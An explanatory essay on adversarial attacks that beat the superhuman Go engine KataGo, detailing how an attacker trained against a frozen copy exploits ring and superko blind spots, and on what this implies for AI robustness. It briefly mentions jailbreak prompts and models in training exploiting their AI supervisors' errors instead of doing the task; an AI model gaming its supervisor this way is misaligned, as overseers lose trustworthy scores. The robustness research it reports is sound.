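# Whether blind spots in game engines predict hidden failures in other superhuman AI

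## Blind spots in chess and Go engines, and the disagreement about them

In 2022 a team of researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and it found a way of playing that beat KataGo in nearly every game. By early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, had learned the method from the program's games and was using it to win without a computer's help.

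Players call chess and Go programs engines. The best engines are superhuman, which here means that they beat the best human players in the kind of game they normally play, though not necessarily from every possible position. An engine's average-case performance is how well it does in the situations that ordinarily arise. Its worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations that suit it least, including any that an opponent steers it into. The Go engine KataGo has very good average-case performance and very bad worst-case performance. Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in a July 2024 interview for Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that he had wrestled with the word "superhuman" and that his group now preferred "typically superhuman". David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told the magazine that strong Go engines are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

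Engines are stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, reports that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one in a 2026 exhibition match, but Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Pelrine's method exploits a blind spot, a class of situations that a system misjudges consistently and with confidence, so it does not require playing Go as well as the engine does. Chess engines also have oddities, including contradictory evaluations of positions that are equivalent under the rules. Since engines learn from data with neural networks, as most current AI systems do, the discovery raised the question of whether other systems that outperform people on average also have failures that nobody has yet found.

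### The game and the engines

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points cannot be captured, because the opponent can never fill both at once. When two opposing groups cannot both survive, each player races to fill the other's liberties, and players usually work out who will win by counting liberties.

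A group is ring-shaped when its chain of stones closes on itself, typically around a small enemy group that has just enough room to live. Because the stones inside cannot be captured, the ring runs out of liberties like any other group if the opponent also surrounds it from outside. KataGo rates these rings as almost indestructible. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from February 2023, the engine typically gives itself a more than 99% chance of winning until one or two moves before it loses the stones, when it is too late to save them. Meanwhile, it plays elsewhere on the board. The explainer says a weak human player could easily win from the resulting positions. Steering the game into them takes more skill. The explainer puts Pelrine at about sixth dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess, and warns that most of its readers could not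 repeat his feat.

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare its two main ingredients to a player's intuition and reading ahead. The intuition comes from a policy network, which assigns a probability to each candidate move in a position. The reading ahead is a tree search, in which the engine follows promising moves, likely replies and replies to those, spending more effort on the lines that look best. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so a value network estimates who will win from the position reached. Each simulated continuation counts as one visit. KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European professional without search, and at a superhuman level with 4,096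 visits per move.

Both networks learn from self-play, in which the engine plays a great many games against copies of itself. The policy network is trained to favour the moves that the search settled on, and the value network to predict the actual results of the games. Better networks improve the search, and a better search gives the networks better examples to learn from. The opponent always matches the learner's strength, so the difficulty rises as the engine improves. The drawback is that the engine practises mostly on positions that its own style of play produces, and large rings seldom turn up in them.

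### What each side takes the result to mean

Gleave and his co-authors hold that capability does not bring robustness, the ability to avoid bad failures even in the worst case. Researchers had known for nearly a decade that adding imperceptible noise to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and many expected such failures to vanish once systems became capable enough. KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to an attacking program. Wang and colleagues (2023), who reported the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, stress that the program wins by inducing blunders rather than by playing Go well. Gleave told *Scientific American* that if researchers cannot fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing similar problems in chatbots, such as prompts that make a model give out harmful information it was trained to withhold.

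He worries more about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Many proposals for making AI safe rely on one model to score the work of another, and a model under training may earn high scores by exploiting its supervisor's errors instead of doing the task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which sets out the research programme that the Go work belongs to, treats weak supervisors as the main danger and acknowledges that even superintelligent systems may never become robust.

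A DeepMind team had separately found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero, and Gleave and colleagues call two distinct exploits against two distinct programs strong evidence that the whole AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. That conclusion seems premature. The AlphaZero version was only of human-expert strength. Also, in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, a commenter pointed out that an early draft of the DeepMind paper described a glitch in how the engine valued passing at the end of a game. This sounded a lot like a trick that Gleave's team had found in KataGo and patched by hand before discovering the ring attack. The DeepMind paper gives too little detail to settle the matter.

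The plainest statement of the sceptical view came from a commenter in the same discussion, who called the result "a curiosity at best" because the cause was probably known, involved large loops on a game board, and would almost certainly be removed by new training. Wu's earlier reply to the February explainer gives this view considerable support, whether or not he shares it. He proposed, with more than 70% confidence, that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing running totals from each point to its neighbours. In his account, this works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times. Large rings that matter probably arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

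One writer replied to the sceptic that the two sides were arguing about different questions. The writer conceded that once KataGo's developers had repaired this flaw, nobody might ever meet another, but only because so few people have a reason to look. Further flaws could still exist, and the writer doubted that the sceptic would accept odds of a thousand to one against finding any in fifty researcher-years of work. For the writer's side, Go was just an illustration of a weakness in deep learning generally. Anyone who thinks that enough training will cure that weakness should therefore name the systems that will be free of such flaws, in a form that others can check before superintelligent systems arrive. The writer added, pointedly, that in 2015 many people with this outlook would have predicted that attacks on image classifiers would not carry over to a vastly superhuman Go engine.

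The sceptic made no such prediction, answering that the remark had concerned only this vulnerability, which exploits a weakness of one type of network and looks solvable. That position is defensible but much narrower than "curiosity" suggests, since it leaves open whether KataGo has other flaws, let alone whether other systems do. The demand for predictions also applies to the other side, since anyone who believes that all deep learning systems have such flaws should say what result would count against that belief. The reply did not include one.

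### Three claims inside one argument

Gleave recalled in the LessWrong discussion that when he began the project, a number of people told him he was wasting his time. About half of them thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a vulnerability in a superhuman engine. The other half said that such vulnerabilities obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident, and he regrets not having run even an informal survey. The two opinions, as he reports them, are compatible, because a flaw can exist and still be nearly impossible to find.

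The disagreement involves at least three claims: that failures of this kind can exist in any trained system, that they are common and easy to find, and that they arise from causes other systems share. Each can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that trained systems have hidden failures rests partly on theory. Training reduces a network's errors on the examples it sees but does not guarantee accuracy on others. Tree search has a worst-case guarantee, as Gleave noted, but only in the limit of infinite search, which no engine reaches. KataGo shows that superhuman strength does not by itself rule out such failures, though no number of examples could show that every trained system has them. A strong system that withstood a long, well-funded search by capable people would be evidence against the claim, but weak evidence, because the searchers may have tried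 the wrong things.

Researchers can measure how common such flaws are and how hard they are to find by looking at the computing power an attacker needs compared with what it took to train the victim, the access the attacker has, and how many separate flaws turn up after the first is repaired. The Go result is less alarming than its headline because the flaw was hard to find. Gleave had thought it highly likely that flaws existed but was very unsure how hard finding them would be. After the team patched the early passing trick, it doubted that the method could beat the improved KataGo and considered cancelling the training run. It let the run continue because it had idle processors, and a few days later the attacker's win rate jumped. Another commenter contrasted this with image classifiers, where an attack usually takes seconds, and observed that Go enthusiasts had used open engines for about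 six years without noticing the rings. Someone else guessed that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas would have found the flaw within ten weeks, but nobody ran that experiment and it is no longer possible.

The number of flaws matters as much as the effort needed to find the first one. The February explainer describes two possibilities. KataGo may have nearly the right concept of a living group, with a bug or two that further training could fix, or it may have "a huge field of miscalibrations" in which a new attacker can always find another flaw. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried three defences and found new attacks that undermined them. This makes the second possibility more likely for Go, but it does not show whether the same is true in other domains.

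Inferences about language models depend on the claim about shared causes, for which the evidence is weaker. Wu ran three other engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions, and all of them badly misjudged rings, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo. But these engines are closely related, since each learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Their shared failure therefore doesn't show which common feature causes it. One of the paper's authors made the same point in the discussion of the explainer, wondering whether the cause was the convolutional network or AlphaZero's training method.

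Wu edited troublesome positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring but still enclosed the group inside, and the misjudgement disappeared. This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. The implications for other systems depend on how broadly the cause is described. If the cause is an error in counting liberties, the flaw is specific to Go, since a language model has no liberties to count. Under a broader description, KataGo learned a rule of thumb that fits almost all of its training games but fails on the rest, and any system that learns from examples could do the same. Choosing between these descriptions requires testing systems that lack one of the suspected causes. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the ring attack also works on a Go engine the researchers built with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network.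 This is evidence against convolution as the sole cause, but it doesn't show whether the flaw extends beyond Go.

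## How a system can be superhuman on average and still be beaten

Whatever the cause, KataGo's misjudgment of rings has almost no effect on its results in ordinary games, but it loses nearly every game against an opponent who knows how to provoke the error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports these results, and their meaning depends a good deal on how the team ran the experiment.

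### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

The team trained its attacker in much the same way as KataGo, but instead of playing a copy of itself, the attacker always played a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses. The attacker learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the team wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It could place stones or pass, like any other player.

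The attacker's one privilege was that it could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, though it could not see the weights, the numbers inside the network that produce that output. Anyone who runs a copy of an engine has at least this much access. An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the engine would. That assumption would have been badly wrong here, so when the attacker looked ahead, it drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. This method models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches.

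A network that starts from random weights loses almost every game to a strong engine, so it has very little to learn from. The team therefore trained the attacker against a sequence of older KataGo versions, which KataGo's developers have published from its entire training history. The attacker began against an old, weak version and moved on to the next when it was winning more than half of its games.

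The first attacker trained in this way learned to make KataGo pass too early. It took one corner for itself and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But the games used computer rules, under which an area that still contains enemy stones earns no points. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of those. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it then lost by about 86.

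Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules more often than under any others, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. This answers the objection that the rules were unfair to KataGo. But the trick was shallow, and it stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits of search per move.

The team then patched KataGo by hand, forbidding it to pass while a pass could still change the result. The patched engine was about as strong as the original and won all 1,000 games against the pass attacker. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the patched engine, found the cyclic attack. It trained against eleven versions of KataGo without search, then against the strongest version with search, which was doubled in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072. About 40% of the way through training, the attacker was beating KataGo without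 search by capturing large groups, mostly not rings, in tangles of stones that either side could take at any moment. That method hardly ever beat KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker later switched mainly to capturing rings, and it learned only near the end of training to set traps deep enough to beat KataGo with search.

### Win rates, cost and losses to beginners

The finished cyclic attacker used 600 visits per move in every match. Against the unpatched KataGo it did as follows.

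| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched engine with 4,096 visits, the attacker won 95.7% of games, so the patch had not created the weakness. The last two rows are much less precise than the first two, because with only 50 games the true win rate could easily be 13 percentage points away from the measured one. The attacker clearly loses more often as KataGo searches more, but there are too few games to tell whether the drop from 82% to 72% is real. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the attacker had never trained against anything close to that much search.

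Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched engine with 4,096 visits. The pass attack had taken only 0.13%. Fourteen percent is far more compute than a hobbyist would use, but far less than it would take to train a better Go engine by the same methods.

The attacker's other results rule out the possibility that the team trained a better Go engine by some more efficient route. A Go novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. One flaw in this test is that the attacker's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. The team doubts that a better model would have helped much, because the attacker also did badly against some older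 versions of KataGo. The scores also suggest that the attacker is not a better engine. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, it usually wins by more than 100 points, but when the trap fails it loses by about 127 to 283, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap.

### Average win rate and exploitability

Two formulas make the distinction exact. Let w(π, ρ) be the average score of player π against player ρ when they alternate colours, counting 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If q(ρ) is the share of π's games that it plays against ρ, then

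average win rate of π = Σ q(ρ) × w(π, ρ), summed over all the opponents that π ordinarily meets.

A perfect player scores at least ½ against anybody. Exploitability is the distance between that guarantee and the player's score against the opponent best suited to beat it:

exploitability of π = ½ − min w(π, ρ), taken over every possible opponent.

The sum weights each opponent, giving zero to any that π never meets, but the minimum ignores these weights. Any attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well as the attacker. KataGo with 4,096 visits scores 2.7% against the cyclic attacker, so its exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50.

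A player's results against strong opponents may not show how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against a perfect player, who picks at random, but loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to work out the best possible opponent exactly. Against a fairly weak learned player, a nearly perfect player won only 30% of what the best possible opponent would have won, because it played to be safe against any opponent rather than to exploit this one's mistakes.

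For Go and chess engines, the exact exploitability figure is nearly useless. These games have no dice or hidden cards, so if an engine always answers a given position the same way, and some line of play takes it from a won position to a loss, an opponent can memorise that line and win with it every time. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is, by this measure, exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Every practical engine probably has such a line, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go.

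They therefore propose measuring how much training it takes to learn to beat the engine, and Wang and colleagues likewise report the attacker's compute use alongside its win rate. The experiment added a measure of the compute required and the finding that the winning method is a general plan rather than one memorised sequence of moves.

### Why a rating hardly registers a blind spot

Suppose an engine plays opponents of its own strength and wins half of its games, except when a position falls in its blind spot. That happens in one game in 1,000, and the engine wins only 10% of those games. Its overall win rate is 0.999 × 50% + 0.001 × 10% = 49.96%, which is 0.04 percentage points lower than it would be without the blind spot.

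Players usually express strength as an Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Between nearly equal players, each Elo point changes the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. The blind spot lowers the engine's win rate from 50% to 49.96%, which lowers its rating by about 0.3 Elo. Telling those two win rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about six million games, so no tournament would reveal the difference.

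If the opponent can reach the bad position in every game, the engine wins 10% of its games instead of 49.96%, although the engine hasn't changed. The opponent doesn't need to be good at anything else. Even if it loses every game in which it fails to reach the position, it wins most of its games as long as it reaches the position in more than 56% of them, because 0.56 × 90% is just over 50%.

The one-in-1,000 figure is close to Wu's guess about how often large rings matter, while the 10% is only for illustration. The real attacker steers very reliably. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the attacker had lost to KataGo and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring, and in the other six KataGo broke out. People can steer as well. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, at the time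 the strongest bot available on the same public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage that a human professional would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine.

A blind spot is much less serious if no opponent can steer the game into it. The same team composed a board position that people find easy, but when KataGo plays it out against itself, the side that should win loses 40% of the time. The position looks nothing like one from a real game, and the team doesn't claim that an opponent could bring it about. Counting the positions that an engine misjudges would therefore be a poor measure of the danger without some account of how an opponent could reach them.

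### Why self-play can leave the gap open

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. These results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ratings usually work in Go because results are mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. No set of ratings can describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

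The evidence that KataGo is superhuman also relies on transitivity. KataGo with 512 visits has never played a long match against the world's best humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through a chain of comparisons that begins with another engine's 20 straight wins over leading professionals. They put it at about 4,500, while the top human at the time was rated 3,845 on the same scale. With that gap, the human would be expected to win about one game in 44. The estimate is reasonable for opponents who play normal Go. The same formula predicts practically no wins for an attacker of beginner's rank.

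Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give the general result. Write φ(v, w) for the advantage of player v over player w, for instance v's chance of winning minus ½. In any game in which the two sides have equal chances and one's gain is the other's loss,

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

The number f(v) works like a rating. The term c(v, w) is the cyclic part, which for every player averages to zero over all opponents. So f(v) is v's average result, up to a constant, and averaging over the whole population of players removes c. The attacker has a very low f but an enormous c against one opponent. A large set of match results can therefore give a precise estimate of an engine's average strength without revealing its weakness to such an attacker.

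Balduzzi and colleagues explain that self-play assumes the cyclic part is small. Each new version trains to beat the last, on the assumption that it will then also beat everything the last one could beat. In rock-paper-scissors the learner would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning at every step without getting any better. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on unexploitable play, for example by having each player respond to the whole history of its opponent's strategies. But the proofs assume exact calculation and unlimited time, so they don't guarantee this for a finite training run with neural networks.

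KataGo's history looks partly like such a cycle. By the end of its training, the pass attacker beat the strongest version almost every time, but its win rate against a much older and weaker version had fallen to about 22%. An attacker trained against the older version did better against that version than against the newer one. Further training had evidently made KataGo stronger in general while replacing some weaknesses with others. But the older version also had a smaller network, so training may not explain the whole difference.

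### Whether cycles disappear near the top

Researchers had a serious reason to expect otherwise. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the strategies of games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many styles that counter one another. Towards the top, skill matters more than style, and the shape narrows to a point at perfect play. If KataGo were near that point, cycles should pose little threat to it.

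The wide middle can be proved to exist. In Go, two players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information through the stones they place on one half of the board before the game is decided. Two strategies can use those bits to identify themselves to each other, then play to win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can assign any results, including ones that put 2^1000 strategies in a single cycle. No sensible player would adopt these strategies, and the proof uses them only to show how large a cycle the rules allow.

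The narrow top is a hypothesis, supported by data from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, found the same pattern, with the most cycles at middling strength and fewer towards either end. A result from chess also seems to fit, but it may have another explanation. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own copy of AlphaZero, and it learned to beat an early chess version but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, a problem that a curriculum is meant to solve. Their chess victims were also weak by the standards of chess engines. The same method did better in Go. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of that work reports win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800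 visits, a player whose strength they put between the world's top 300 and slightly above Lee Sedol.

The cyclic attack is hard to reconcile with a narrow top at KataGo's level. Czarnecki and colleagues also describe an idealised version of their picture, in which strategies lie in layers, every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and each cycle stays within one layer. KataGo, an amateur and the attacker form a cycle, so they would have to share a layer. That layer isn't narrow if it holds both a 17-kyu player and an engine far stronger than any professional.

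Two explanations could reconcile this with the hypothesis, and both seem partly right. First, the top of the figure is perfect play, and an engine can be far better than people without being near it. Nobody knows how far below it KataGo is. Second, the measured shapes depend on which strategies the researchers sampled. People and ordinary training runs produce players that try to be good in general, and cycles among such players may well become rarer as skill increases. An attacker built to beat one particular victim would not appear in such a sample. Balduzzi and colleagues warned a year earlier that a player who seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits in two video game programs, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and suggest that cycles trouble learning algorithms more than people.

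Results from other games help show whether this is peculiar to Go. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, studied a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players hide their hands. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples possible versions of the hidden cards, plans its turn against them, and wins 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Following a published method, Rubin then trained a separate attacker against a frozen copy of each agent. The attacker ended up winning 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching agent, a gap of 28 percentage points between two agents that were nearly even head to head.

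In the attack tests, however, the searching agent knew which cards were in its opponent's deck and considered 16 samples of the hidden cards, while in the even match it did not know the deck and considered 64. With the deck known, it won 59.6% against ByteRL, so the searching agent that was attacked was probably somewhat better than ByteRL to begin with. Rubin warns against comparing the two sets of figures directly, although the paper's discussion does so. There was also only one attack run per agent. The 28-point gap is probably too large for these problems to explain, so it is good evidence that head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability in this game. It is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, since Rubin did not compare either agent with human players, and theorists most expect cycles in games with hidden information.

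### What "superhuman on average" means

In Scientific American, Wu described strong Go engines as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases, which fits these results well. However, the average depends on who the opponents are. For example, an engine might win 99% of its games against ordinary human players and 3% against people who use the ring attack. If one opponent in a hundred uses the attack, the engine wins 98% of its games overall. If half of them do, it wins 51%. Publishing an attack can therefore lower an engine's average even if the engine stays the same, because more opponents may learn to use it.

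The second half is harder to interpret because nobody has measured the human worst case. The cyclic attacker needed about a million training games against opponents that never learned from a loss. No professional could play that many games without learning from them, and one who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. Some of the difference between KataGo's worst case and a professional's therefore comes from the professional's ability to learn between games. A professional who couldn't do that might have blind spots too.

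The comparison is much simpler for a single position. In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring, and with it a huge lead, by playing any of several straightforward moves. The expert judged that someone who had been playing for a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, so it handled that position worse than a beginner might have.

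## Rare situations in training data

Wu suggests that KataGo overlooks such moves because it counts liberties in a way that fails on rings, and because its training games contained few rings. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he was 70% confident only in this broad explanation and said some details might be wrong. It is still a hypothesis, and some parts have held up better than others.

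### Counting liberties around a ring

In each layer of KataGo's convolutional network, every point on the board receives information only from adjacent points, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, the network therefore has to relay the count from stone to stone over many layers.

A natural way to count a group's liberties is to keep running totals. Suppose a total of three arrives at a stone from its eastern neighbour, and the stone has an empty point to its north. A total of four then goes to its western neighbour. Other totals travel from west to east, and adding the totals from both sides to the stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole group. This works for any group that branches like a tree, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

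One example of a ring is a square of 20 black stones, six to a side. White occupies 14 of the 16 points inside and leaves two separate points empty, neither touching the ring, so Black can't capture the group inside. White also occupies every point around the outside except three, each next to a different black stone and none next to a corner. The ring has three liberties, and White captures it in three moves if Black plays elsewhere.

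A person can count these liberties by going round the ring and listing each empty point once, so the list has three entries no matter how many times the person goes round. Running totals don't record which liberties have already been counted. After 20 steps, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals have each gone all the way round and include all three liberties, so at a stone with no liberty of its own they add up to six. After 40 steps, each total has gone round twice and the sum is 12.

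If one corner stone is white instead of black, the white group inside is still enclosed, because stones don't connect diagonally. Black's other 19 stones still form a single group with three liberties. But this group has two ends, where the totals stop, so the sum is three after 20 steps and still three after 40. A real network would not store such tidy numbers, but in Wu's account this kind of counting is roughly what makes a ring look much safer than it is.

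A later commenter in the same discussion compares this to a common programming mistake. A routine that explores connected points without recording which ones it has visited works on branching structures but fails on loops. Keeping the record takes extra memory, so the faulty version is easier to write and perhaps easier for a network to learn. The commenter acknowledged having no direct evidence that KataGo does this.

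According to Wu, small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the eight stones around a single empty point, and that shape is very common. Large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason are rare. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. At his upper estimate of 0.1% of games, ten million training games would include 10,000 with such a ring, plenty for a person to learn from. But training reduces the average error over all games, and handling rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity for very little gain.

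### How well the explanation holds up

The explainer's author doubted that miscounting fully explained the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that in his edited positions, breaking the ring removed the error, and it made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the surrounding stones or between them and the group inside.

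*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a similar test that also looked inside the network. The team moved or recoloured one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best moves or the fate of any group, then compared the positions before and after. Each of the 256 channels in layer 26 is a map of the board, and a few of them changed across the whole board when the ring broke. Retraining KataGo on ring positions altered the same channels, and they did not react when the team edited a position whose ring was already broken. However, the retrained network began to differ from the old one several layers earlier, so these channels may only reflect an earlier error. The test shows where the network reacts to rings, but not that it counts liberties more than once.

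*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examined Leela Zero and found a small part of the network responsible for evaluating ladders, which are capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board. It did not explain the ring error, and nobody appears to have published a full account of that error's mechanism since.

KataGo's developers include liberty counts in the network's input because Go engines sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured. Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones. If the hypothesis held in its simplest form and the error were just a matter of counting liberties, KataGo should be much less prone to it, but Wu saw the same misjudgement in all four engines he tested.

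His comments on the Leela Zero study suggest a better version. He expects a strong network to track something closer to the number of moves an opponent would need to capture a group, including preparatory moves that the raw liberty count leaves out. He also suspects that the network counts eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, more than once around a ring. This fits KataGo's extreme confidence better, because a group with many liberties can still die, while a group with two or more eyes is almost always safe. A network that counts one eye several times will therefore be nearly certain that the group is alive.

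The convolutional part of the explanation has less support. The vision transformer engine also loses to the ring attack, even though it can relate distant points directly. Relaying counts between neighbours therefore can't be necessary for the error, though it may still be how KataGo goes wrong. Like KataGo, the transformer learned from self-play, so it probably also saw very few large rings.

The best evidence that rarity matters comes from changing the training data. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wu spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. After two months, he reported that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically for many of these positions and that the improvement showed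 no sign yet of levelling off. He inferred that rings had previously made up a much smaller share of the training data. But the result is weak evidence about how the network counts, because practice on rings should help under almost any explanation.

Practice also helped less than one might expect, since retrained engines still lose to new versions of the ring attack. Wu attributes this to the vast number of kinds of ring position. The ring may be larger or smaller and may or may not have an eye, the group inside may be alive or dead, and each nearby group may have any number of liberties. Self-play explores a similar variety of ordinary capturing races, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. An attacker needs to find only one kind of ring position that the network still gets wrong, and which one it finds is largely a matter of chance.

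### A rule that almost never matters

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on KataGo that doesn't involve a ring. It is called the gift attack because KataGo repeatedly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. This is usually harmless because KataGo can capture one stone back. In the attack, recapturing would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which Go's superko rule forbids so that games can't go on for ever. The attacker uses its extra move to make a second eye for a group that would otherwise have died.

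In a game annotated on *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the attacker two stones at move 206, when losing them didn't matter. By move 344, the attacker had a dead group that needed only one more eye to live, and KataGo revived it with the same kind of offer. At move 366, KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board and lost the game.

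Tseng and colleagues find this strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, its input marks the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even if the rule didn't exist. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. In nearly every position the choice of superko rule makes no difference, and similar shapes, made harmless by a different order of moves, arise fairly often in real games.

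The marks in the input probably don't help because they cover only the current move. The recapture becomes illegal only after the attacker takes the stones, so it isn't marked when KataGo decides whether to offer them. This would fit Wu's observation that the error is only two or three moves deep and that search corrects it more easily than the ring error.

Counting how often the shape appears in training would not have revealed this flaw. The shape was fairly common, and so were games played under superko, but games in which superko decided what happened to the shape were extremely rare. Rarity alone doesn't cause a blind spot, since almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new to the engine, and KataGo plays most of them superbly. In both errors, a simpler rule of thumb gave the right answer so often that training did little to replace it.

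### Whether broader training fills the gaps

A language model's pretraining covers a far wider range of situations than self-play does, and some evidence from image recognition suggests that this should help. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, performs unusually well on pictures that differ from those in the standard training sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the possible reasons and found that the advantage depended on which collection the training pictures came from, not on the size of the training set, the use of captions or the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's advantage an open question. These results concern natural changes in the pictures, such as a new source, rather than pictures chosen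 by an attacker.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted, in *Embers of Autoregression*, that models would do worse on tasks that are rare online, and on tasks whose correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even when likelihood has no bearing on what is correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

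One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, but neither is harder to decode. In the paper's example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

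| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy, common or likely case | Accuracy, rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

The Pig Latin result is the closest parallel to KataGo's rings, because the model had learned the usual version of a procedure better than an equally simple variant. The decoding and reversal results also involve a bias towards likely-sounding text, which comes from next-word prediction and has no obvious counterpart in a Go engine. GPT-4 was also far from superhuman at these tasks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rarity causes errors in systems with very broad training, but not that such errors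 persist once a system becomes superhuman at the task.

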